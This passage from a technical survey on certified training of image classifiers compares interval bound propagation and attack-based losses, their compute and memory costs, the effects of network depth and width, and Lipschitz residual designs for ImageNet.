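The effects of loss and tuning are also harder to separate than this sum suggests. Kaulen and colleagues' search also tuned κ, the weight on the ordinary loss within the IBP loss. Gowal and colleagues lowered κ to one half during training, and *CTBENCH* used the bound-based loss alone. In the search, the IBP network with the highest certified accuracy had a κ of about 0.87, so the "plain IBP" of 2026 puts most of its weight on the ordinary loss. MTL-IBP combines the two losses in the same way but uses attacked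 images in place of clean ones, so much of its 9-point lead probably comes from that substitution.

The choice among attack-based losses seems to matter much less. SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet was 20.46% when it first appeared, and De Palma and colleagues got 25.85% from the same loss later that year. Kaulen and colleagues reached 28.86% with τ around 0.002, which shrinks the box to a few thousandths of a colour step. De Palma tuned four attack-based methods in one codebase and averaged several runs of each. CC-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all scored between 26.3% and 26.5%, and IBP-R reached 25.95%. In the *CTBENCH* column, by contrast, MTL-IBP is nearly 7 points ahead of SABR.

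Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods by single networks, because each method offers a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. They instead compare Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which no other setting is better on one measure without being worse on the other. On TinyImageNet, SABR's front runs from a network with 42.27% clean and 23.13% certified accuracy to one with 40.61% and 28.86%. The second network has 1.7 points less clean accuracy but 5.7 points more certified accuracy, so a paper that reported only the first would make SABR look poor. On their fronts, SABR is the better choice for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy.

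The benefit of mixing in attacks also depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the tuned IBP network reached a certified accuracy of 35.35%, and a tuned MTL-IBP network with higher clean accuracy reached 35.27%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. Because 1/255 is a small radius, the gains on TinyImageNet may not carry over to larger radii on the same images.

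### How far to trust the re-tuned figures

The 30.67% certified accuracy is higher than the 28.19% that was the best result De Palma and Melis and colleagues reached with a teacher network. But it is the best result of a long search that used the test images to choose the settings. De Palma also tuned on the evaluation images, and both papers describe this as common practice.

To see how much tuning on the test set inflates results, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10, choosing the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images. At 2/255, every resulting front was worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 nearly all were. They did not repeat this on TinyImageNet, so the size of the bias there is unknown. The search also trained each candidate only once, so luck affects its results. When they retrained with three random seeds, the standard deviation was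 at most 0.5 points, which is too small to explain the whole 4-point gap between their MTL-IBP result and De Palma's.

Other signs suggest that the best achievable result may be higher than 30.67%. The search chose an α of 0.001, the lowest value it allowed, and smaller values may do better. Kaulen and colleagues also trained on batches of 512 images to make full use of their GPUs, although their early experiments showed that large batches hurt results. They ranked candidates using bounds that take little compute, and ran branch-and-bound only on the finalists. For the seven SABR finalists on TinyImageNet, the rank correlation between the initial and final rankings was only 0.39, so the search may have discarded some good networks.

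### Why few papers use downscaled ImageNet

Nobody seems to have run a comparable search on downscaled ImageNet. In De Palma's 2026 survey of results, the entry for plain IBP is still the 2018 network, which predates the newer initialization and was never verified with branch-and-bound. The rise from 6.13% to 13.56% therefore combines the effects of better losses, tuning and verification, and the published figures do not allow a breakdown like the one for TinyImageNet.

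The obstacle is computing time. De Palma's CC-IBP network took 3.6 days to train on one GPU, and verifying all 50,000 evaluation images would take an estimated nine more days. At that training speed, the 300 training runs in Kaulen and colleagues' search would take almost three years on the same GPU, not counting branch-and-bound. De Palma tested SABR and MTL-IBP on the smaller datasets but left them out here because of the computation required.

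Checking a small sample takes less compute but can give a misleading result. One of De Palma's networks had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 evaluation images and 13.96% on the full set.

All these networks take 64×64 images. Averaging pixels preserves an ℓ∞ certificate, so a classifier that shrinks full-size photographs to 64×64 by averaging and then applies De Palma's network keeps the 13.56% certified accuracy at 1/255 on the originals. An interval-trained network that takes full-size images would have to beat that figure for the higher resolution to be worthwhile.

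## What bound-based losses cost in time and memory

A training step on interval bounds takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step, and a step that uses an expressive loss with a one-step attack takes about four times as much as an ordinary step. Neither figure depends on the number of classes, whereas the computation needed for linear bounds originally grew with every added class.

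### Counting passes

An ordinary training step takes one round, which is a forward pass of a batch of images through the network to compute the loss, followed by a backward pass to compute the gradients. Nearly all the work in every method is passing numbers through the same layers, so the number of rounds shows roughly how much computation a loss requires.

IBP takes two rounds, one for the centres of the intervals and one for the half-widths. Adding the ordinary loss on the clean image takes a third, because the centres soon stop matching the clean values. In the earlier example, unit B had a clean value of 0.1, at the centre of its interval from −0.1 to 0.3. The ReLU raises the lower end of the interval to 0, which moves the centre to 0.15 but leaves the clean value at 0.1.

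An attack with k steps takes k rounds, since each step needs a gradient, and the loss on the finished attack takes one more. CC-IBP and MTL-IBP also need the two rounds of IBP. SABR passes only its small box through the network, so it needs one round fewer than they do.

| Loss | Rounds per training step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 |
| IBP | 2 |
| IBP plus ordinary loss | 3 |
| Adversarial training, k-step attack | k + 1 |
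| SABR, k-step attack | k + 2 |
| CC-IBP or MTL-IBP, k-step attack | k + 3 |
| CROWN-IBP, K classes | K + 1 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 3 |

Training with a teacher network adds a little computation to each step. Melis and colleagues say their method requires the computation of IBP and PGD training, plus one forward pass through the teacher. Lipschitz networks don't need a second pass per image to compute their bound, because it depends only on the weights.

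### Why linear bounds depend on the number of classes

The computer finds a linear bound's weights on the input values by working back from the output through the layers, replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it. This takes about as much computation as one backward pass for each output.

The straight lines depend on the lower and upper limits of every hidden unit, and finding those limits is the larger part of the computation. CROWN treats each hidden unit as an output and works back from it to the input. The last convolution of CNN-7 has 32,768 units on a CIFAR-10 image, so one training step would require tens of thousands of passes.

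Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses*, reduced the time and memory needed by using random projections. If every input can move by up to ε, a weighted sum with weights a₁, …, aₙ can move by at most ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). The computer needs only the sum of the absolute weights for each unit, and it can estimate this sum without computing each weight. It fills an input with random numbers from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, and passes them forward through the linear layers and the straight lines. The result at each unit is also a Cauchy variable, and the median of its absolute value equals the sum of the absolute weights. One forward pass gives a sample for every unit in a layer.

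With m random inputs, the sample median has a typical error of about 1.57/√m, or 22% for 50 inputs. This estimate may be too low, which is acceptable in a training loss, but a certificate needs the exact sum.

CROWN-IBP avoids the problem by using IBP to bound the hidden units and linear bounds only for the final scores. With K classes, bounding the margins between the correct class and the others takes K − 1 rounds, and IBP takes two more. Each training step therefore takes 11 rounds for 10 classes, 201 for 200 classes and 1,001 for 1,000 classes.

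### Loss fusion

Xu and colleagues removed the dependence on K by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding each margin. If vᵢ is the lead of wrong class i over the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + e^v₁ + e^v₂ + …).

The logarithm is an increasing function, so an upper bound on the sum gives an upper bound on the loss. Loss fusion replaces each exponential with a straight line above it that joins its values at the two ends of the interval for vᵢ. These lines add up to a single linear function of the scores, which one pass propagates back to the input. The method takes three rounds for any number of classes.

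Suppose two wrong classes have leads t and −t, where t depends on the input and ranges from −1 to 1. Bounding the leads separately allows both to be 1, which gives a loss of log(1 + 2e) = 1.86. Loss fusion replaces e^v with the line 1.54 + 1.18v. Adding the lines for the two classes cancels the terms in t and leaves 3.09, so the loss is at most log 4.09 = 1.41. This is also the true worst case, which occurs when t is 1 or −1.

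In that example, both calculations use the same intervals for the leads. In practice, loss fusion takes these intervals from IBP, while CROWN-IBP without fusion bounds the leads more tightly, so fusion can give a looser loss. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran CROWN-IBP both ways on CIFAR-10 in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. At a radius of 8/255, certified accuracy was 33.1% without fusion and 31.2% with it. At 2/255, in a version that used linear bounds until the end of training, it was 56.4% without fusion and 39.6% with it. With ten classes, the higher accuracy may justify the extra rounds.

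### Measured time and memory

Xu and colleagues timed CNN-7 on four GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards with 44 GB of memory in total. The batch size was 256 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for TinyImageNet. Each cell gives seconds per epoch, then memory.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9 s, 4.4 GB | 56.7 s, 4.2 GB |
| IBP | 22.2 s, 7.1 GB | 112.1 s, 7.1 GB |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 33.4 s, 10.3 GB | 163.3 s, 10.6 GB |
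| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | 56.1 s, 20.5 GB | out of memory |

IBP took 1.9 to 2.0 times as long as ordinary training, and CROWN-IBP with fusion took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long, close to the factors of 2 and 3 predicted by counting rounds. Without fusion, CROWN-IBP took 4.7 times as long on CIFAR-10, well below the predicted 11, probably because the GPUs can process the bounds for several classes in parallel. The count predicts training time less accurately for other architectures. On TinyImageNet, a WideResNet took 3.1 times as long with IBP and 4.8 times as long with fused CROWN-IBP, which used 39 of the 44 GB of memory available.

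Memory is the tighter limit for linear bounds. Training has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass to compute gradients. IBP stores two numbers for each unit, but CROWN-IBP without fusion also stores one coefficient per class for each unit. For CNN-7 on TinyImageNet, the largest batch that fitted on the four cards was 3,600 images for ordinary training, 1,100 for IBP, 600 for CROWN-IBP with fusion and 12 without it. At these batch sizes, an epoch of CROWN-IBP took 98 seconds with fusion and 4,344 seconds without it.

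Twelve images on four cards is three per card. Downscaled ImageNet has five times as many classes, so the unfused method probably couldn't fit even one image per card on this hardware. Even with enough memory, the extra classes and 12.8 times as many images would lengthen an epoch to 3.2 days. Xu and colleagues used linear bounds for 80 epochs on that dataset, which would take more than eight months at this rate. The fused version would need about 21 minutes per epoch, or 28 hours in all. Earlier work with linear bounds used 32 TPU cores with up to 512 GB of memory.

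### Shorter schedules

The number of epochs has changed more than the time each one takes. The table gives the epochs spent raising the radius, then the total.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | De Palma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 800 of 2,000 | 80 of 160 | 80 of 260 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 400 of 800 | 20 of 80 | 80 of 160 |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 80 of 240 | – | 20 of 80 |

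For TinyImageNet, Xu and colleagues state a total of 800 epochs, and Shi and colleagues cite the same total, but the phases that Xu and colleagues list add up to 1,000.

Long training schedules compensated for poor initial weights. In a layer where each unit has n inputs, PyTorch's default random weights multiply the average width of the intervals by √n/4, after allowing for the ReLU, which halves the width on average. In CNN-7's dense layer, which has 32,768 inputs on CIFAR-10, the factor is 45. Training at small radii gradually shrinks these intervals. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor 1. They also add the penalties described in the previous section and put batch normalization after every layer except the last.

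On TinyImageNet, their CNN-7 reached 17.64% certified accuracy in 80 epochs. The best earlier network, Xu and colleagues' WideResNet, had reached 15.86% in 800 epochs. Most of that improvement did not require the new initialization or penalties, because plain IBP with the extra batch normalization reached 17.16% on the same 80-epoch schedule. The two groups also cropped the images differently, so batch normalization may not explain the whole improvement.

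An experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 separates the effects of the changes better. With 160 epochs of training, plain IBP certified 30.8% of test images when batch normalization followed only the convolutions, and 33.0% when it also followed the hidden dense layer. Adding the initialization and penalties together raised this to 34.4%. Adding the initialization without the penalties did not help, giving 32.4%.

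Shi and colleagues' timings imply about ten hours on one RTX 2080 Ti for their TinyImageNet run, while Xu and colleagues' imply about 100 hours on four GTX 1080 Ti cards for the WideResNet. The larger network and the linear bounds explain part of the gap, but the tenfold cut in epochs matters most.

Training schedules that are too short also reduce certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues' full method reached 31.2% certified accuracy after 70 epochs, 3.2 points less than after 160. Short schedules hurt Fused CROWN-IBP more, and it often did worse than plain IBP, so its tighter bounds did not reliably justify the extra computation.

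### One run on downscaled ImageNet

Training time on a new dataset is roughly the number of images times the number of epochs times the time per image for each part of the loss. Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on TinyImageNet with one RTX 2080 Ti and measured 282 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 431 for IBP, and 500 for IBP with the penalties. Downscaled ImageNet has 12.8 times as many images of the same size, so an ordinary epoch would take about an hour and an IBP epoch about an hour and a half.

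In De Palma's 80-epoch CC-IBP schedule, every epoch after the first needs both interval bounds and a one-step attack. The attack takes one standard forward and backward pass, and the loss on the attacked image takes another.

| Part of the run | Estimated hours |
|---|---|
| Warm-up, 1 epoch | 1 |
| Attacks and losses on attacked images, 79 epochs | 159 |
| Interval bounds, 79 epochs | 121 |
| Penalties during ramp-up, 20 epochs | 5 |
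| Total | 286 |

The estimated total is 11.9 days, whereas De Palma reports roughly four days for training on this dataset. The hardware may explain much of the difference, since De Palma's cluster included cards from the GTX 1080 Ti up to the much faster A100. The estimate also counts the attack as a full round, although the attack needs no gradients for the weights, and counts image-loading time more than once. Timing a few hundred steps on the intended hardware is therefore a more reliable way to plan a run, and the round counts are best used only to compare losses.

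The attack side takes 56% of the total and the interval bounds take 42%. With the eight-step attack that De Palma uses on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the attack side would grow to 714 hours and the whole run to 35 days. Linear bounds would take most of the time in Xu and colleagues' 240-epoch schedule. Scaling up their WideResNet timings gives about 12 days on four GTX 1080 Ti cards, with 60% of that time spent on the 80 epochs of fused CROWN-IBP.

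Training a teacher network can double the computation. For downscaled ImageNet, De Palma trains the teacher for 30 epochs with a ten-step attack, which takes 330 rounds per training image, compared with 317 for the CC-IBP schedule itself.

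## Choosing depth and width under interval bounds

Making a network bigger has helped little under interval bounds, though it usually improves the network under ordinary training. Doubling the width of CNN-7 added less than half a point of certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, making a network deeper than seven layers lowered certified accuracy even on the training images.

### Interval growth in an untrained network

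Ordinary training often starts from He weights, which are random numbers with standard deviation √(2/n) for a unit with n inputs. This size keeps the typical value of a unit about the same from layer to layer, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Half-widths can't cancel. The average absolute value of a normally distributed weight is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so a unit whose inputs all have half-width r has an average half-width of

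n × √(2/π) × √(2/n) × r = 1.13√n × r.

A 3×3 convolution over 64 channels has n = 576 and therefore multiplies half-widths by 27. (The factor of 19 given earlier was for slightly smaller weights, of typical size 1/√n.)

The ReLU then halves the average width. It trims the interval [−1, 3] to [0, 3] and its mirror image, [−3, 1], to [0, 1]. Random weights make the two equally likely, so the average width falls from 4 to 2. The net factor for n = 576 is therefore 13.5. Shi and colleagues derived the same formula and measured 13.54 over 100 random trials.

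The table compounds this over CNN-7 on CIFAR-10. The last column belongs to the remedy described below.

| Layer | Inputs per unit | Interval growth, He weights | Running total | Signal factor, smaller weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 13.5 | 40 | 0.074 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 13.5 | 540 | 0.074 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 19.1 | 10,300 | 0.052 |
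| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 19.1 | 197,000 | 0.052 |
| Hidden dense layer | 32,768 | 102 | 20 million | 0.010 |
| Output (no ReLU) | 512 | 25.5 | 510 million | 0.078 |

At a radius of 1/255, the interval bounds on the class scores have half-widths of about two million, while the scores are of ordinary size. Each additional convolution over 128 channels multiplies the half-widths by 19.

Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, let ordinary training work on very deep networks, but they don't stop interval bounds from widening with depth. The widths of the two intervals also add, so even if the block keeps interval widths constant, the sum's interval is twice as wide as the input's. Shi and colleagues suggest halving the next layer's weights to compensate.

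### What smaller weights cost

Shi and colleagues use smaller weights, with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The growth factor is then n × √(2/π) × √(2π)/n = 2 before the ReLU and 1 after it, so the interval width stays the same.

The ordinary signal shrinks instead. Each layer multiplies its variance by n/2 times the variance of the weights, which is n/2 × 2π/n² = π/n. The typical size of the signal is therefore multiplied by √(π/n) per layer, or 7.4% for n = 576. This factor is exactly the inverse of the interval growth under He weights, because rescaling a layer's weights rescales the signal and the intervals together. The intervals are therefore as wide relative to the signal as under He weights.

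Batch normalization restores the signal by dividing each unit by its standard deviation over a batch of images, which also stretches the intervals by the same factor. Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 with batch normalization in every hidden layer. After one epoch, intervals widened by a factor of about 100,000 between the first layer and the last with their initialization, compared with 12 million under PyTorch's default. (These figures assume the published logarithms are natural.) A few epochs later, the widening in the two networks was within a factor of two.

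Batch normalization cancels any rescaling of the weights just before it, so most of the early advantage probably comes from how weight size affects the training steps. A step of a given size changes the direction of a small weight vector more than that of a large one.

Batch normalization also keeps more units switched on. In Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255, adding it raised the share of units that were on for every allowed input from 7% to 21% and cut the share that were always off from 91% to 76%. Certified accuracy rose from 30.1% to 34.4%.

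### Propagation tightness

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao and colleagues measure the quality of interval bounds in a way that does not depend on the scale of the weights. Propagation tightness is the half-width of the smallest interval that contains every possible output, divided by the half-width that IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the two half-widths are

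|W₂W₁|ε and |W₂||W₁|ε.

In the earlier example, without the ReLU, the difference between units A and B is (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − 0.5. Changing each input by up to 0.1 can change this difference by up to 0.2. IBP adds the half-widths of A and B and gets 0.4, so the tightness is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues approximate the ratio by keeping only the units that are on for a given image and using a very small radius. On a small network for handwritten digits, the approximation was within 0.5% of the exact value at radii up to 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1.

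In an untrained network, tightness falls as width grows. Each input affects each output through d paths, one per hidden unit. The true effect is a sum of d terms with random signs, which grows like √d, but IBP adds their absolute values, which grow like d. For two linear layers, the ratio of the true effect to the IBP estimate is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 hidden units and 0.040 for 1,000.

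Adding depth reduces tightness far more than adding width, because each further pair of layers multiplies the upper limit on tightness by a factor well below 1. With 500 units in each hidden layer, tightness is at most 0.00018 for seven layers and 0.00000003 for thirteen. Mao and colleagues confirmed these trends on CNN-7 using Shi and colleagues' initialization. The initialization kept the bound-based loss nearly constant as depth increased, but tightness still fell exponentially.

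### How training tightens the bounds

IBP training raises tightness because the bound-based loss penalizes wide intervals. Mao and colleagues prove that, for linear networks, a small step that reduces the extra loss due to the intervals does not reduce tightness. They assume that changing the weights affects IBP's half-widths proportionally more than the true half-widths.

IBP is exact for two linear layers only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign, which severely limits the weights. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its two weights. In the example, x₁ raises A and B equally, so its effects on A's lead over B cancel, but IBP adds their sizes.

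If no weight is zero, this condition also links the signs of different outputs. For example, if two features both raise the score for "cat", they must either both raise or both lower the score for "dog". In a d×d overall matrix, training can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs freely, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Zero weights relax the constraint by letting different outputs use different hidden units, which may be one reason extra width helps.

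The next table gives Mao and colleagues' measurements on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. Each cell lists tightness, clean accuracy and certified accuracy, in that order. COLT trains layer by layer without interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. The accuracies for those two methods come from earlier papers.

| Training | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 0.001; 81.2% / – | 0.007; 69.3% / – |
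| COLT | 0.009; 78.4% / 60.7% | 0.057; 51.7% / 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033; 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124; 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182; 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950; 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803; 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977; 42.2% / 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the method with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033, because a branch-and-bound verifier can compensate for loose interval bounds on a network this small. At 8/255, the two methods with nearly exact bounds certify the most images.

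In a separate experiment with a three-layer network, the regularization that comes with high tightness reduced certified accuracy at small radii and increased it at larger ones, with the crossover somewhere between 1.3/255 and 2.6/255. The usual radius on TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet, 1/255, is below that crossover, although the crossover may be different on those datasets.

### Deeper and wider networks

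Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Certified accuracy on the training images, measured with interval bounds, peaked at seven layers and then dropped. Overfitting cannot explain the drop, because it occurred on training data. After training, tightness fell with depth up to seven layers and then rose, which they interpret as stronger regularization in the deeper networks.

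Increasing width worked better than increasing depth. As width grew from half to sixteen times the standard, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, but by less and less. The gains on test images were small, as the table shows. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard CNN-7 | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% / 55.85% | 68.06% / 56.18% |
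| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43% / 60.87% | 80.46% / 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 79.89% / 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% / 34.17% | 47.83% / 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78% / 34.12% | 51.56% / 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33% / 19.46% | 25.40% / 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63% / 21.21% | 28.97% / 21.36% |

Widening the network raised certified accuracy in six of Mao and colleagues' seven comparisons. They write that width helps in every setting, but their figures show a slight fall for IBP at 8/255. Most of the differences are below 0.5 points, which is not much more than chance variation. When Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 five times on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Six gains out of seven still suggest a real benefit, but doubling the width of every layer roughly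 quadruples the number of weights.

Widening helps narrow networks much more than wide ones. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, widening a fully connected network's six hidden layers from 100 to 400 units raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9%, while tightness fell from 0.87 to 0.80. On TinyImageNet, halving CNN-7's width lowered certified accuracy by about 0.7 points with either loss. The standard CNN-7 already seems wide enough to get most of the benefit.

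### Residual networks and other architectures

DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt add shortcuts between layers in different ways, and they usually beat plain convolutional networks under ordinary training. Xu and colleagues trained all three with fused CROWN-IBP, and Shi and colleagues later trained two of them with their improved IBP. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Experiment | CNN-7 | DenseNet | WideResNet | ResNeXt |
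|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 33.4% | 32.4% | 32.2% | 31.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.4% | – | 34.1% | 33.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 15.9% | 13.1% |
| Shi and colleagues, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.6% | – | 17.3% | 14.2% |

CNN-7 is ahead in every comparison except Xu and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiment, where WideResNet leads by 3.2 points. CNN-7's hidden dense layer may explain this exception. It causes more interval growth than any other layer in the network, and Xu and colleagues did not put batch normalization after it. Their WideResNet had a hidden dense layer for CIFAR-10 but not for TinyImageNet. CNN-7 took the lead once Shi and colleagues added batch normalization after the dense layer.

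The later comparison does not rule out an advantage for large residual networks. Shi and colleagues used a WideResNet for TinyImageNet that was one-fifth the size of Xu and colleagues', and their ResNeXt had very narrow layers (a bottleneck width of 8), which tend to widen intervals.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) compares the bound-based loss of untrained networks on CIFAR-10. The loss for CNN-7 was almost a hundred times that for a five-layer network, and the loss for PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, was several orders of magnitude larger than both. The paper uses interval bounds to improve empirical robustness, or resistance to attacks, but lowering the loss reduced this robustness more in the residual network than in the smaller ones.

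### What interval bounds can certify in principle

Some of the difficulty is inherent in interval arithmetic. Suppose a classifier must put −1 and 1 in one class and 0 in the other. It can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and compare the result with a threshold t. If x lies between −r and r, each ReLU can reach r, so the interval for the sum goes up to 2r, although |x| never exceeds r. IBP therefore certifies 0 only for radii below t/2 and the outer points only for radii below 1 − t. The best compromise is t = 2/3, which certifies all three points for radii below 1/3. An exact method with t = 1/2 could certify them for radii below 1/2.

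*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For simple one-dimensional datasets with only three points, no ReLU network lets IBP prove every true statement about its robustness. Networks with a single hidden layer face a stricter limit, since there are simple datasets that none of them can provably classify under interval analysis, even if IBP need not prove every such statement.

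The loss can still be made as small as we like. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for every continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs, some ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds arbitrarily close to the true range. In the three-point example, some network can therefore be certified at any given radius below 1/2. The theorem does not show that training would find such a network, or that the network would be small enough to use.

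Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, study when IBP training succeeds for a two-class network with one hidden layer, training only that layer. If the perturbation radius is small enough and the layer is wide enough, IBP training certifies every training image with high probability.

For N training images with d colour values each, the permitted radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/(d^2.5 × N³) if the other quantities in the formula stay fixed. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the denominator is about 6×10²², so the theorem covers only radii far below one colour step, however wide the network is.

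Wang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish handwritten twos from fives at a fixed radius of 0.04. Even with 80,000 hidden units, the certified error on the training images stayed far from zero. At larger radii, training got stuck at the level of random guessing.

### Looseness, regularization and optimization

Loose bounds alone do not explain why larger networks gain so little, because the bounds are nearly exact after IBP training and a better verifier certifies few additional inputs. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) also finds that a method with tighter bounds in general can certify less on a given network. On handwritten digits, almost all of the paper's IBP-trained networks had extremely low certified accuracy under DeepZ, a tighter method that tracks how units depend on one another. Networks trained with DeepZ did equally badly under IBP.

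The best evidence for over-regularization comes from SABR, whose box size can change while the architecture and certified radius stay the same. When Mao and colleagues shrank the box on CNN-7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose until the box had 0.4 times the full half-width and tightness fell below 0.5. Full-size intervals therefore restricted the weights more than certification required.

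Optimization matters too. Wang and colleagues' networks failed at a fixed radius of 0.04. Shi and colleagues used a deeper network and raised the radius gradually, and they certified about 89% of test images of all ten digits at a radius of 0.4. On TinyImageNet, they improved CNN-7's certified accuracy by 5 points over Xu and colleagues' result, even though they changed the architecture only slightly and used looser bounds during training.

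Optimization probably also explains the drop beyond seven layers. A deeper network can copy a seven-layer one by having its extra layers pass every value on unchanged, provided they are wide enough and don't shrink the feature map. IBP is exact for such layers, so the best 13-layer network should certify at least as many training images as the best seven-layer one. Since the trained 13-layer network certified fewer, training must have missed better weights. The strong regularization that Mao and colleagues observed would then be a result of starting training with very loose bounds, not a limit on what deep networks can do. One could test this by inserting pass-through layers into a trained CNN-7 and continuing to train, instead of starting from random weights as the depth experiments above did.

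## Building residual networks with tight Lipschitz bounds for ImageNet

Skip connections did not help Lipschitz certification at first, because the usual bound on a residual block, the unit that contains the skip connection, is far too high. In 2023, a redesigned block led to the first deterministic certificates on full-size ImageNet, with 35.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Later refinements raised this to 37.6% without generated training data.

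### The bound on an ordinary residual block

A standard residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a small network of two or three layers. If g has Lipschitz constant K, two inputs at distance d give outputs at most d + Kd apart, so the block's constant is at most 1 + K. With K = 1, the bound for twelve blocks is 2¹² = 4,096, even if the network's true Lipschitz constant is much smaller. A margin of 0.5 would then certify a radius below 0.0001.

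For a residual block x + g(x), where g has Lipschitz constant K, the bound 1 + K is exact only if g pushes two inputs apart along the line that already separates them. If g(x) = −0.5x, the bound is 1.5, but the block computes 0.5x, so its true constant is 0.5. If g rotates every vector by 90 degrees, the bound is 2, but the block stretches distances by only √2. Twelve such blocks in sequence have a true constant of 64, but the bound is 4,096, 64 times too high. Hu, Zou and colleagues consider the exact case unlikely in practice because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

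### The linear residual block

Their network, LiResNet, has no nonlinearity inside the block, which computes x + Conv(x). The sum of two linear maps is linear, so the block is equivalent to a single convolution. Its kernel is the learned kernel with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. In the example above, −0.5 becomes 0.5, and the bound is exact.

LiResNet applies its nonlinearity, MinMax, after the residual addition. MinMax groups the channels into pairs and sorts the two values in each pair. Sorting preserves the vector's norm, whereas ReLU sets every negative value to zero.

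Power iteration estimates the Lipschitz constant of the combined convolution. It repeatedly applies the map and its transpose to a vector, which turns towards the direction that the map stretches most. For a map that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other alone, starting from (1, 1) gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00. During training, a few rounds per step are enough if each step starts from the previous step's vector. The estimates approach the true value from below, so a certificate requires running the iteration to convergence after training.

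A trained LiResNet is a plain convolutional network because each block collapses into one convolution. To test whether the residual form still helps, Hu, Zou and colleagues trained three architectures with 256 channels and the same loss. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolutions | Standard residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
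| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6% | 38.0% |

The plain network and LiResNet can represent the same functions, so the 7.1-point gap at twelve blocks on CIFAR-10 must come from training. LiResNet also divides each convolution's contribution by the square root of the number of blocks, which keeps a deep network close to the identity function at the start of training. Standard residual networks train at every depth but do not improve with added depth, as expected if the loose bound limits their performance.

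The residual branch can also be nonlinear, as in an older design called the convex potential layer (CPL). It computes x − 2Wᵀσ(Wx + b)/‖W‖², where σ is usually a ReLU and ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. Using both W and its transpose in this form guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For example, with a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A CPL network with 236 million parameters certified 64.4% of CIFAR-10, and a LiResNet with 5 million parameters matched that result.

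For ImageNet, LiResNet has twelve blocks with 588 channels. The stem, the 14×14 convolution described earlier, comes before the blocks. After them, the "neck" shrinks the 16×16 feature map with another convolution and converts it into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The "head" computes the class scores, using a unit-length weight vector for each class.

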